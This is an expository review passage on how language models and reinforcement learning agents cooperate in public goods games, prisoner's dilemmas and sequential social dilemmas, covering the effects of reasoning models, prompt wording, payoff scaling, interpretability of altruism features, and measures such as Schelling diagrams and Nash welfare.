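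In Li and Shirado's one-shot games, Gemini 2.0 Flash contributed in all 100 trials of the public goods game and cooperated in 96 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. In the first round of Affonso's games, it cooperated about 13% of the time. The games differed in many ways, but the option labels are one likely reason for the gap. Li and Shirado always called the cooperative choice Option A, while Affonso used neutral letters and varied both the letters and their order.

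Li and Shirado also ran two punishment games in which Option A was to pay to punish someone. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose Option A in every trial of these games, and in 396 of 400 trials across all four games. Its cooperation rate may therefore reflect a preference for the first option. GPT-4o chose Option A in 96 of 100 public goods games but in only 13 of 100 trials of one of the punishment games, so a preference for the first option does not explain its high contributions.

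The prompt's language and the personality it describes also affect contribution rates. Huynh and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in ten-round games in English and Vietnamese. All three models contributed more when the multiplier was higher, as people usually do in repeated games. Cooperation began at roughly 40% to 60% and then fell, more steeply in Vietnamese than in English, although the payoffs were identical. When the prompt gave the players a selfish personality, GPT-4o never contributed, and the other two contributed about 1% to 2% of the time. An average over selfish and cooperative personalities therefore depends on how many of each the researchers include.

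Teo looked for a single rule behind such behaviour in the Qwen 2.5 models, which range in size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Teo drew on level-k theory, in which a level-0 player chooses without strategy, a level-1 player gives the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player gives the best reply to level 1, and so on. Teo proposes that a model recognises the type of game and plays throughout at a level fixed by its training.

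Contributions stayed flat or rose over ten rounds at every model size, whereas people's contributions fell in the experiment Teo used for comparison. The models gave more when told that the game had no fixed end than when they knew the number of rounds, but they didn't give less in a round the prompt identified as the last. Teo takes this as evidence that the models respond to the kind of game but not to which round they are in.

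These results fit a player that doesn't learn during the game, but they are weak evidence about its depth of reasoning. Contributing nothing is a dominant strategy, so a selfish player should choose it at every level from 1 up. Steady contributions must come from level 0 or from a goal other than the player's own points. Gemini 3 Pro's sudden defection in the tenth round shows that Teo's finding about last rounds doesn't hold for all language models.

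### Models that reason before answering

Reasoning models are language models that developers have trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. Li and Shirado compared four of them with similar models from the same developers. They also included a dictator game, in which a player decides how many of 100 points to give to a partner who starts with none. In each cell, the first figure is for the standard model and the second for the reasoning one:

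| Models | Points given in dictator game | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o, o1** | 50, 42 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking** | 47, 30 | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1** | 49, 28 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking** | 41, 32 | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |

The reasoning model gave less than the standard model in every comparison, but the drop in the public goods game ranged from 6 to 98 points. Standard models from different developers also differed widely. DeepSeek-V3, a standard model, cooperated in 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning cooperated in 96 of 100.

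Each pair except Claude's consists of two separately released models, which may differ in more than reasoning. Li and Shirado therefore also tested a single model, GPT-4o, and varied how it reached its answer. Its contribution rate was 96% when it answered directly and 33% when it had to write 15 reasoning steps first. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut the rate by 58%, though GPT-4o may have taken the request as a sign that its first answer was wrong.

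GPT-4o and o1 then played in groups of four for ten rounds, without being told that the game would be repeated. Groups of GPT-4o kept contributing nearly every time, while groups of o1 contributed about 20% of the time. In groups with two of each, the overall contribution rate fell from 57.5% to below 50%, as GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed more.

Li and Shirado report average earnings of 3,932 points for the GPT-4o groups and 740 for the o1 groups. Under the rules they describe, a player would earn 1,000 points over ten rounds if everyone kept their points and 2,000 if everyone contributed, so these can't be one player's total earnings. They could be the group's total gain from contributing, which is at most 4,000. If so, the average GPT-4o player ended with about 1,983 points and the average o1 player with about 1,185, a much smaller difference than between the reported figures.

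Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also found lower contributions from reasoning models, in games they ran in early 2025:

| Model | Type | Share contributed | Joined the group with punishment | Gave 5 tokens or fewer of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | Standard | 94% | 99.6% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | Standard | 74% | 59% | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | Standard | 72% | 98% | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | Standard | 69% | 98% | 0% |
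| **o3-mini, high effort** | Reasoning | 63% | 70% | 30% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | Reasoning | 55% | 100% | 0% |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | Reasoning | 46% | 43% | 7% |
| **o1-preview** | Reasoning | 46% | 48% | 51% |
| **o1-mini** | Reasoning | 27% | 28% | 69% |

The paper's subtitle, in which reasoning models "Become Free-Riders", describes o1-mini well but not o3-mini at low or medium effort, which gave about half of its tokens each round. Fallucchi and colleagues found that people who always gave about half showed more signs of confusion than people who matched others. Contributions from o3-mini also rose with reasoning effort, though the high-effort figure comes from a single run.

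Higher contributions didn't always bring higher earnings. If nobody paid to punish, a player earned 40 tokens per round when nobody contributed and 52 when everybody did. The high-effort o3-mini contributed 63% but earned only 37 because its copies spent so much on punishing one another.

Affonso's later results weaken the general claim about reasoning. In the same ten-round games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without its thinking mode and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated more than DeepSeek-V3, at 36.6% against 31.0%. The standard models in this study also wrote visible text while choosing, so the difference in reasoning may be smaller here than in comparisons where one model answered directly.

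### Why reasoning models might give less

Reasoning models may be better at working out that keeping tokens earns a player more than contributing them. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' games, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff, while Llama 3.3 explained a contribution of 20 tokens as a way to maximise the project's earnings "and, by extension, my own payoff". In a group of seven, that contribution returns only 4.6 tokens to the player, a net loss of 15.4. The student who misread the payoffs in Houser and Kurzban's experiment gave a similar explanation. But Llama also mentioned possible rewards from other members, which could cover some of the loss, and a model's stated reason may not be what determined its choice.

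Calculation can't be the whole explanation, because it leads to keeping the points only if the goal is to earn points for oneself. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of trials when Li and Shirado gave it no goal, but never when Huynh and colleagues described it as selfish. It can therefore choose selfishly even though it isn't a reasoning model.

The training that produces reasoning models might also weaken a tendency to be generous. Li and Shirado suggest that developers use human feedback to teach chatbots cooperative answers, while reasoning techniques come partly from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Teo found some evidence that training matters, since versions of Qwen 2.5 trained to follow instructions gave about 8 percentage points more in the last five rounds than versions trained only to predict text. The dictator game tests generosity with almost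 nothing to calculate, and all four reasoning models gave less in it. But o1 gave only 8 points less than GPT-4o in that game, while its contribution rate in the public goods game was 76 percentage points lower. A general loss of generosity would not easily explain such different drops.

A third possibility is that reasoning models treat the game as a problem with a correct answer, which they assume is the choice that earns them the most. When Li and Shirado had GPT-4o divide the decision into five steps, the first was to clarify the objective and the last was to "ensure self-interest", although the prompt had not mentioned self-interest as an aim. In their prompt for choosing a group, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues told the models to reason deeply about "the best strategy" and showed them a history that included their rank. In Andreoni's experiment, merely showing people their ranks halved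 contributions.

Stating the goal in the prompt would help separate these explanations. If researchers told both kinds of model to maximise their own points, any differences in how they interpret the task should disappear, but a standard model that miscalculates would still contribute too much. If the prompt instead said that the points would become money for real people and left the choice open, a less generous model should still contribute less. Affonso planned to vary the stated goal but did not do so on a large scale.

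## Whether a language model's contribution responds to the incentives

Researchers can investigate why a language model contributes by stating a goal in the prompt. They can also use methods from the experiments on human confusion, which changed what a contribution cost, who gained from it and how the instructions described it. A model's contribution is harder to interpret than a person's because the model's training text includes descriptions of these same experiments. A model that gives half of its tokens might be pursuing a goal that the payoffs serve, following a norm of sharing learned in training, repeating the usual human result, reacting to a detail of the wording, or misjudging the payoffs.

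### What each test can separate

The five causes predict different responses when the game changes:

| Change to the game | Seeks its own points | Follows a norm of sharing | Repeats a remembered result | Reacts to wording | Misjudges the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Options listed in another order** | No change | No change | No change | Changes | No change |
| **New story, same payoffs** | No change | May change | Changes if the story hides the source | Changes | May change |
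| **Contributing now pays the giver** | Switches to giving everything | Little change | Little change | Little change | May give too little |
| **Nobody else can benefit** | No change | May give less | Little change | Little change | No change |

A model that ignores the payoffs may be following a norm or repeating a remembered result, and it is hard to tell which. Giving the game a new story helps, but it can also change which norm seems to apply.

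The broadest set of such tests is SILICA, a benchmark of five classic experiments. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran it on 12 open-weight models (models anyone can download), for a total of 9,115 runs. In the public goods game, four copies of a model played ten rounds with 20 points each and m = 0.4. Bin Tareaf posted the analysis plan in August 2026, about three hours before the first run. To match people, a model's average contribution had to be reliably within 10 percentage points of the human figure, which was 50% of the endowment in the first round and 15% in the last.

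| | Prisoner's dilemma, all rounds | Public goods, round 1 | Public goods, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human figure** | 20–50% | 50% | 15% |
| **Qwen3 32B** | 95% | 15% | 0% |
| **Qwen3 14B** | 85% | 50% | 50% |
| **Qwen3 8B** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 94% | 55% | 97% |
| **Mistral 7B** | 100% | 54% | 78% |

Eleven models completed enough public goods runs to compare. Eight matched human contributions in the first round, but none did in the last. Seven gave more at the end than at the start, and three gave the same. Only Qwen3 32B reproduced the human decline in contributions, and it started far below the human level.

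The first-round match with the human average is weaker than it sounds, because Qwen3 14B averaged exactly half in all 30 of its runs, whereas the human average combines people who give everything, nothing and amounts in between. Splitting the points evenly, repeating the published figure or choosing at random would each produce an average near 50%. The later rounds are evidence against the simplest kind of memorisation, though, because the decline in human contributions is as well known as the starting point, and a model repeating the literature should have reproduced both.

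### A strategy method for models

Bin Tareaf also ran the same game with simulated players who imperfectly match others' contributions, and contributions fell from 48% to 7%. The rules therefore allow a decline, so something about the models kept their contributions from falling.

Teo used a version of the strategy method to test whether the Qwen 2.5 models match others' contributions. The prompt stated the others' average contribution, from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of 2, and each model answered 20 times at every step. For each extra token in that average, the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.12 to 0.23 tokens more, depending on the temperature setting. The 7-billion model gave 0.25 to 0.34 more and the 32-billion model 0.47 to 0.70 more, close to what Teo takes as the human range (0.5 to 0.7). Yet the models' contributions did not decline in the repeated game.

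Teo concludes that the models can respond to others but do not update during play. That may be right, but the slopes alone can't show it, because whether contributions rise or fall also depends on what a player gives when the others give nothing. If four players with the average table from Fischbacher and Gächter's experiment (1 token plus 0.43 per token of the others' average) respond to the previous round, their contributions fall and settle at 1/(1 − 0.43), or about 1.8 tokens. Players who give 8 tokens plus half of the others' average are also conditional cooperators, but their contributions would rise from a start of 10 and settle at 16.

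The chance to punish usually raises human contributions, but in SILICA it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment, and didn't change in the two that never punished.

### The same game in different words

Bin Tareaf separated changes that present the same information differently from changes that add or remove information. Changes of presentation, such as listing the options in another order or writing the history as a story instead of a table, shifted behaviour significantly in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changes of content, such as a selfish persona or a moral label on the options, did so in 56 of 111.

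Most rewordings made no detectable difference, although with ten runs per version the tests could miss small effects. The exceptions had large effects. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prisoner's dilemma, Qwen3 14B's cooperation fell from 85% to about 27%, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 40 percentage points. In the public goods game, Qwen2.5 7B contributed 21 points more when its persona appeared as a table instead of a sentence. None of these changes affects what a choice earns, so neither the payoffs nor a stable norm can explain the differences.

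Asking for step-by-step reasoning counts as a change of content, and it cut Qwen3 8B's cooperation by 99 percentage points. A player who had already worked out the payoffs would have had no reason to switch, so the original 100% cooperation rate probably had little to do with the payoffs.

Another result shows that the effects of wording can easily be mistaken for memory. In a naming game, 24 copies of a model meet in pairs and earn points by choosing the same name from a list of ten. Several models agreed from the first meeting, as if they knew how the published experiment ends, but every copy had seen the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf gave each copy its own order, most models still agreed on a name, though they usually took 1.5 to 2.5 times as long, so part of the instant agreement came from the shared order.

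### When the remembered result stops paying

In another set of variants, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that the familiar human behaviour no longer earned the most. In the prisoner's dilemma variant, cooperating earned more than defecting in every round, whatever the other player did.

This variant is a weak test for most of these models, because nine of the twelve already cooperated more than 80% of the time in the ordinary game. If they went on cooperating, the reason could be the new payoffs, a norm or habit. The variant is more informative about defection. Qwen3 32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds, although defecting could only lose it points. Random error would have shown up in earlier rounds too. Most likely, the model has learned that players defect at the end of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and it applies this even though the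 new payoffs remove the reason to defect. Three of ten models showed such last-round defection.

Bin Tareaf describes payoff reversals for the other four games but not for the public goods game. Raising m above 1 would reverse the incentive there, and it would be a better test than the prisoner's dilemma variant because many models give about half to begin with, so their contributions can rise. With m = 1.2, a model that seeks its own points should give all 20, while one that reproduces the usual human result should still give about 10. A model that stayed at 10 might instead be following a norm of splitting evenly, so the test would also need a version with an unfamiliar story.

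SILICA's clearest result on incentives comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Normally both get nothing after a rejection, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, the responder got 40 points for rejecting, so the best policy was to reject anything below 40. Bin Tareaf showed every model the same series of offers from 10 to 50:

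- R1-Distill, the only model with reasoning training, rejected offers up to 37 more than 95% of the time and accepted offers of 40 or more.
- Qwen3 32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to where people draw the line in the ordinary game.
- Qwen3 8B accepted everything, including 10 points when rejecting would have brought 40.

An average rejection rate would hide these differences and make a model that rejects almost everything look responsive to the new payoffs. Some models could name the experiment they were in when asked directly, but this didn't predict how they behaved.

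All 12 models were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, and R1-Distill completed only part of the programme. Stronger models make fewer mistakes. In *GENSTRAT* (2026), a benchmark of strategic games, GPT-6 Astra chose an optimal action 99% of the time in games with a known solution. Most other leading models did so 87% to 95% of the time in the hardest third. Models try to win these games, so the result shows that GPT-6 Astra can find the most profitable action, but not that it would take it in a social dilemma.

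### Multiplying every payoff by the same number

Multiplying every payoff in a prisoner's dilemma by ten should not change how someone plays if they care only about the payoffs and make no mistakes, because each option is as good relative to the other as before. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested this with five commercial models in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. In each game, two copies of a model played ten rounds as suspects under interrogation. The prompt called the payoffs penalties. Han and colleagues took the penalties from Huynh and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma (0, 2, 6 and 10) and multiplied them by ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. They ran 10,000 games across five languages.

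| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 37% | 45% | 8 |
| **Qwen3 235B** | 40% | 49% | 10 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 68% | 87% | 19 |
| **GPT-5.4 Nano** | 44% | 68% | 24 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 27% | 91% | 64 |

In all five cases, the gap between the highest and lowest of the ten rates was larger than chance could plausibly explain. Random error as in the logit model doesn't fit the largest gaps. In a one-shot game, a selfish player who makes such errors would cooperate almost half the time when the stakes are tiny and less as the stakes grow, but Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Nano cooperated more as the payoffs grew.

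Most of the change came at or below the original scale, where some penalties are fractions such as 0.02. Han and colleagues list four possible explanations, which their design can't separate. The story and the persona stay the same when the numbers shrink, so they may influence the models more. Models may also process small decimals differently, differences in how companies train their models after the initial stage may matter, and models may have learned a distorted version of how people respond to stakes.

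Han and colleagues gave each player a cooperative or selfish persona, and at the two smallest scales all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. Qwen3 235B and Grok 4.20 did so at every scale. The models may have mistaken the penalties for rewards, which would make the cooperative option look like the selfish one. The Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but included an instruction to maximise a reward. A model playing a suspect and told to be cooperative might also have confessed, taking the instruction to mean cooperating with the police. Han and colleagues checked that their scoring was correct but did not test whether the models understood the game. Asking the models which option leads to the lower penalty would have helped.

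### Varying who gains

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) applied to language models the approach that Goeree and colleagues had used with students. They varied the return to the contributor and the return to the partner separately in a two-player public goods game. They estimated how much weight a model put on the partner's earnings and several kinds of error: ignoring later rounds, repeating the last choice and choosing at random. The prompt included the fixed rule that the partner followed, so the model didn't have to guess how the partner would play.

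Without a persona, the three models, each with around 30 billion parameters, put almost no weight on the partner's earnings in the games. In questionnaire-style tasks, where they only chose how to divide money, they weighted the partner's earnings about equally with their own. The estimates from the questionnaires did not predict play in the games well, so a model that looks generous in a dictator game may contribute little in a public goods game.

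On a scale where 0 means caring only about oneself and 1 only about the partner, the average estimate across three games was 0.05 for selfish personas and 0.93 for selfless ones. These models could evidently make choices that fit the payoffs under either goal, so misjudged payoffs are unlikely to explain their behaviour. Without a persona, they gave the partner's payoff near-zero weight, but this may not extend to human partners, because someone who knows that a partner follows a fixed rule may see no more reason to share with it than with a computer.

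Older and smaller models responded to payoffs less. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) had four copies of a model play an industrialist, a government, an activist and a citizen. When the players had role descriptions, they almost never reached the polluting outcome, even in scenarios where polluting gave each of them a higher payoff and they could see the full payoff table. With the table but no role descriptions, two Qwen models reached it 65% to 90% of the time. A model that followed the payoffs would also have done well in the scenarios where clean choices gave everyone a higher payoff, but the same change cut Qwen 32B's success there from 96.1% to 16.6%.

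### Quizzing a model

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, quizzed three early models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked what a given pair of choices pays, what the highest payoff is, and what had happened in earlier rounds. For most kinds of question, 80% to 100% of the answers were correct, after Fontana and colleagues had revised the prompt to improve Llama 2's score.

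These questions test arithmetic and record-keeping. No published study appears to have also asked models which contribution earns the player the most, which earns the group the most, and whether either answer depends on what the other players contribute. The six Danish questions about purely selfish and purely selfless people would work well for this. Researchers would need to ask them in a separate conversation, because otherwise the model would have its answers in context when it chooses its contribution.

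A model that answers every question correctly may still not use that knowledge when choosing. Fontana and colleagues told the models to collect as many points as possible against an opponent that cooperated at random, whatever the model did, so defecting would always have earned more. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 still cooperated more than people typically do, but they had not been told that the opponent was random. In Li and Shirado's game, GPT-4o contributed much less when it had to reason in writing first, so a model that answers directly may fail to work out something it could have worked out in writing.

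A better test would change what the model knows and see whether its choice changes. If adding the sentence "contributing nothing earns you the most" lowers contributions, the model was probably not using that fact before, though it might also read the sentence as a hint. It also helps to test separately whether a model can carry out a plan. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), a study of a two-player guessing game, includes a task in which the prompt prescribes how often to make each choice and the model only has to comply. Failures on that task are errors of execution, not evidence about the model's goals.

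### Partners who cannot benefit

The human test with computer partners has no exact equivalent for models yet. The closest is in *Evidence of behavior consistent with self-interest and altruism* (Johnson and Obradovich, 2023), which first had models pick their own payoff from a range, with nobody else involved. Only the most advanced model usually took the largest amount, in 92% of trials. The others didn't reliably take more even when doing so affected nobody else, so giving money away in a later dictator game could not count as a sacrifice for them. The most advanced model was also the most generous, and it gave less to a charity or the human experimenter than to another AI. A fixed habit of splitting evenly would not explain that difference.

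Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models in a two-player public goods game that their partner was either "another AI agent" or themselves. The partner earned points in both cases, so this doesn't test for giving without a beneficiary. It doesn't isolate altruism either. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) works out when a selfish player should contribute because similar players choose alike. If each partner copies the player's choice with probability b and otherwise chooses independently, contributing pays when

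b > (1 − m)/[m(n − 1)].

This is the break-even expression from Isaac and colleagues' account of group size. In Long and Teplica's game, with two players and m = 0.8, b only has to exceed 0.25. A model that expects to face itself could easily assume a higher value.

The models did not follow this logic consistently. When both players were instructed to put collective welfare first, Qwen3 contributed 2.8 fewer points per round (out of 10) if it was told it was playing itself. The difference shrank to 0.1 points after Long and Teplica reworded the prompt, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasons.

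A proper computer-partner test would compare two prompts with the same payoff rule. One would say that the other three players are programs whose points go to nobody, and the other would say that they are people whose points become money. No such comparison seems to exist. It would measure whether the stated beneficiary affects the model's contribution. The result would mean something slightly different from the human version, because a model only reads about its partners in a prompt and can't check either description.

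### Inside one model

All these tests use behaviour to infer a cause. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B. In a dictator game, the model gave away 49% of the money when the prompt described it as a generous decision maker and 22% when the prompt described it as a selfish one. Zhang and colleagues split the model's internal activity into millions of features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable idea, and identified the 2,048 that differed most consistently between the two prompts.

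They then changed those features while leaving the prompt alone. One group of features was also active on tasks requiring several steps of reasoning. Copying that group's values from the selfish version into the generous one cut giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a random set of the same size drawn from the leftover features. With no persona in the prompt, pushing the features in the generous direction raised contributions in a public goods game, and pushing them the other way lowered contributions. Answers to three trick arithmetic questions hardly changed, so the effect was not simply a push towards larger or smaller numbers.

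This is good evidence that the model uses some of the same internal processes for giving in different games, which would be surprising if it had memorised a separate answer for each game. However, the features came from contrasting the words "generous" and "selfish", so they may represent the role the model has been told to play. The experiment also shows that changing the features is enough to change a contribution, but it doesn't show that they account for the contributions the model makes without intervention.

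A norm of sharing that a model learned from text or from human feedback could still be a real disposition. People also learn their norms from others, and we still count a person's habit of always splitting the bill as a real disposition. The origin of the norm matters less than whether it guides choices across unfamiliar games and holds up under changes that shouldn't matter. Llama 3.1 8B meets part of that standard, since the same features shift its giving in several games. But in SILICA, swapping the order of two options cut its cooperation by 40 points.

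## Cooperation rates among learning agents

Unlike language models, reinforcement learning agents usually start with no information about the game. They try actions, receive a number called a reward after each one, and gradually favour the actions that earn more reward. In the experiments below, several agents learn at once, and each maximises only its own reward unless the researchers design the reward differently. Researchers therefore know an agent's goal exactly, but its cooperation rate can still be misleading because the agent must sometimes act at random to learn.

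### Two learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, studied two simple agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version, the payoffs T, R, P and S are 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.2. Each agent remembers only the last round, which has four possible outcomes. It stores eight estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting after each outcome. Each estimate is of the total reward that will follow from that action, with later rewards counting for less.

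After every round, the agent updates the number for the action it has just taken:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + δ × value of the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how fast estimates change, and the discount factor δ sets how much the future counts. Suppose α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9. Both agents cooperated last round, and now one defects while the other cooperates again. The defector receives 1.5, the highest payoff in the game. If its stored value of defecting was 9 and the new situation is worth 7, the new value is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (1.5 + 0.9 × 7) = 8.88. The estimate falls despite the high payoff because exploiting the partner led to a worse situation. An agent can learn to cooperate this way without any concern for its partner.

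An agent that always took the action with the higher estimate might never discover that the other one is better. Barfuss and Meylahn's agents therefore explore by choosing at random with probability ε. With two actions, half of the random choices are cooperative, so if ε is 10%, an agent that has learned to defect still cooperates 5% of the time. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) instead defines ε as the probability of taking the action with the lower estimate, so the same agent would cooperate 10% of the time.

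When agents explore only rarely, just three strategies are stable if both agents use them. One is always to defect. Another is a short-memory version of Grim, which cooperates only if both players cooperated in the last round. The third is win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates if both players made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise. Tit-for-Tat is not stable. If the agents stop learning, their long-run cooperation rates are easy to calculate:

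| Strategy of both agents | 10% exploration | No exploration | No exploration, partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always defect** | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| **Grim** | 7% | 0% or 100% | 0% |
| **Win-stay, lose-shift** | 86% | 100% | 50% |

Under Grim, one random defection ends cooperation, which resumes only if both agents randomly cooperate in the same round, a 0.25% chance. Once exploration stops, whether the agents cooperate depends on whether both did so in the round before it stopped. After a random defection, agents using win-stay, lose-shift both defect once and then cooperate again.

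Win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if the agents give future payoffs enough weight. An agent that defects once gets T now and P in the next round instead of R in both, so without exploration the discount factor δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − P), or 0.5 here. Under Barfuss and Meylahn's formula, this minimum rises to 0.60 when the exploration rate ε is 10% and to 0.93 when ε is 30%. At 40%, no value of δ is high enough.

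Agents may also fail to reach a strategy that would be stable. When Barfuss and Meylahn averaged out the randomness in learning, at most 40% to 50% of random starting values led to win-stay, lose-shift. With the randomness left in, the figure rose above 80% in some simulations. Agents that updated their estimates after every round needed about a million rounds to reach high cooperation.

The starting values also affect the cooperation rate. Bertrand and colleagues proved that two agents using the same table of estimates can move from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift if some initial estimates are optimistic enough. At first both defect, and the estimate for defecting falls until cooperating looks better. They then alternate between both cooperating and both defecting until the estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls as well. Without exploration, the cooperation rate rises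 from 0% to 50% to 100%. A researcher who stopped the run in the middle would report 50%, even though the rate would later reach 100%.

### Cooperation as a policy

In a prisoner's dilemma, the researcher labels one action "cooperate". Games in which agents move around over time have no such action. In Gathering, a game from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), two agents move around a grid collecting apples. Each can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent for a while. A single move, such as turning left, is neither cooperative nor uncooperative, so Leibo and colleagues applied these labels to policies, the rules that determine what an agent does in each situation it observes.

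They measured how often agents fired the beam and found that agents became more aggressive when apples were scarce or a hit removed the victim for longer. They then took policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained under the opposite conditions as defectors. By pairing these policies and averaging the rewards over many episodes, they could fill in the payoffs of an ordinary two-player game:

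- R is the average reward when two cooperators meet.
- P is the average reward when two defectors meet.
- T goes to the defector and S to the cooperator when one of each meets.

The game is a *sequential social dilemma* if R exceeds both P and S, 2R exceeds T + S, and either T exceeds R ("greed"), P exceeds S ("fear"), or both. This definition is broader than Dawes's, which requires both greed and fear. Most versions of Gathering that qualified were prisoner's dilemmas.

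The beam results also show that skill can affect a cooperation measure. In Gathering, agents with larger neural networks fired more, probably because aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, so an agent that rarely fires may not have learned to aim. In Wolfpack, a hunting game where cooperating takes more coordination, larger networks made agents more cooperative.

### From pairs to groups

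A payoff table soon becomes unwieldy with more than two players. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) instead uses Schelling diagrams, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, which plot what a cooperator and a defector each earn against the number of other players who cooperate. For the four-player public goods game with 20 tokens and m = 0.4, the diagram is two parallel rising lines, with the free-rider's line 12 tokens above the contributor's.

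Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used the diagram to define a social dilemma by three conditions. Everyone must do better when all cooperate than when all defect. A cooperator must do better among other cooperators than as the only one. Defecting must yield a higher reward than cooperating when few others cooperate (fear), when many do (greed), or both.

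Hughes and colleagues applied the diagram to Clean Up, in which agents earn rewards by eating apples, but the apples grow only if someone cleans a polluted water source. They removed some agents' ability to clean to create defectors, and gave the rest a small reward for the group's success to create cooperators. The diagram shows what these constructed policies earn, but the policies may differ from those agents would learn by themselves.

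Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) used this method in *SocialJax*, drawing Schelling diagrams for nine games. Their cooperators were agents trained on the group's total reward, and their defectors were agents trained on their own reward. In their version of Clean Up, apples grow only if at least three agents clean. If fewer than two agents are cleaning, nobody earns anything even if one more joins them, so the game doesn't meet Dawes's definition, although it does show greed. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports that the diagram for human players of Clean Up met the same conditions as the one for learning agents. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, apply the definition to games with hidden rules, played by language models.

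Others have extended it. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) checks the conditions separately for each agent, since agents may face different payoffs. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) adds a measure of how severe the dilemma is. Suppose every agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The self-interest level is the largest s at which the dilemma disappears. In the linear public goods game, contributing a token changes the contributor's final reward by

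−s(1 − m) + (1 − s)m = m − s,

so contributing pays as long as s is below m. The self-interest level of that game is simply m. Games like Clean Up have no m, and researchers have to estimate the level by training agents.

### Measures that disagree

Perolat and colleagues argued that no single number describes a group of learning agents. Besides total reward, they measured equality, sustainability and peace (how rarely agents were out of the game after being hit). To calculate equality, they added up the differences in reward between every pair of agents, divided that sum by the number of agents times the total reward, and subtracted the result from 1, so equality is 1 when all agents earn the same. Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their rewards, so it is low if they use up the apples early.

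Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, also use Nash welfare, a geometric mean of the agents' rewards that falls towards zero if any agent gets nothing. Here are three imaginary groups of four agents playing Clean Up for 100 steps:

| | Fixed roles | Shared work | Excessive cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time spent cleaning** | 50% | 25% | 90% |
| **Apples eaten by each agent** | 60, 60, 0, 0 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
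| **Total reward** | 120 | 100 | 8 |
| **Equality** | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average time of eating** | Step 50 | Step 50 | Step 80 |
| **Nash welfare** | 7 | 25 | 2 |

The third group cleans the most and has the highest sustainability, but it hardly eats. The first group has the highest total because two agents do all the work and get nothing in return. Equality does not distinguish the second group from the third, and only Nash welfare ranks the second group highest.

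Total output and Nash welfare can also rank groups of real agents differently. In Mohamed and colleagues' experiments with five agents, the most productive group ate 1,530 apples and had a Nash welfare of 70. Its two poorest agents did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest earned nothing. Another group ate about 12% fewer apples but divided the apples and the cleaning almost equally, and its Nash welfare was 270.

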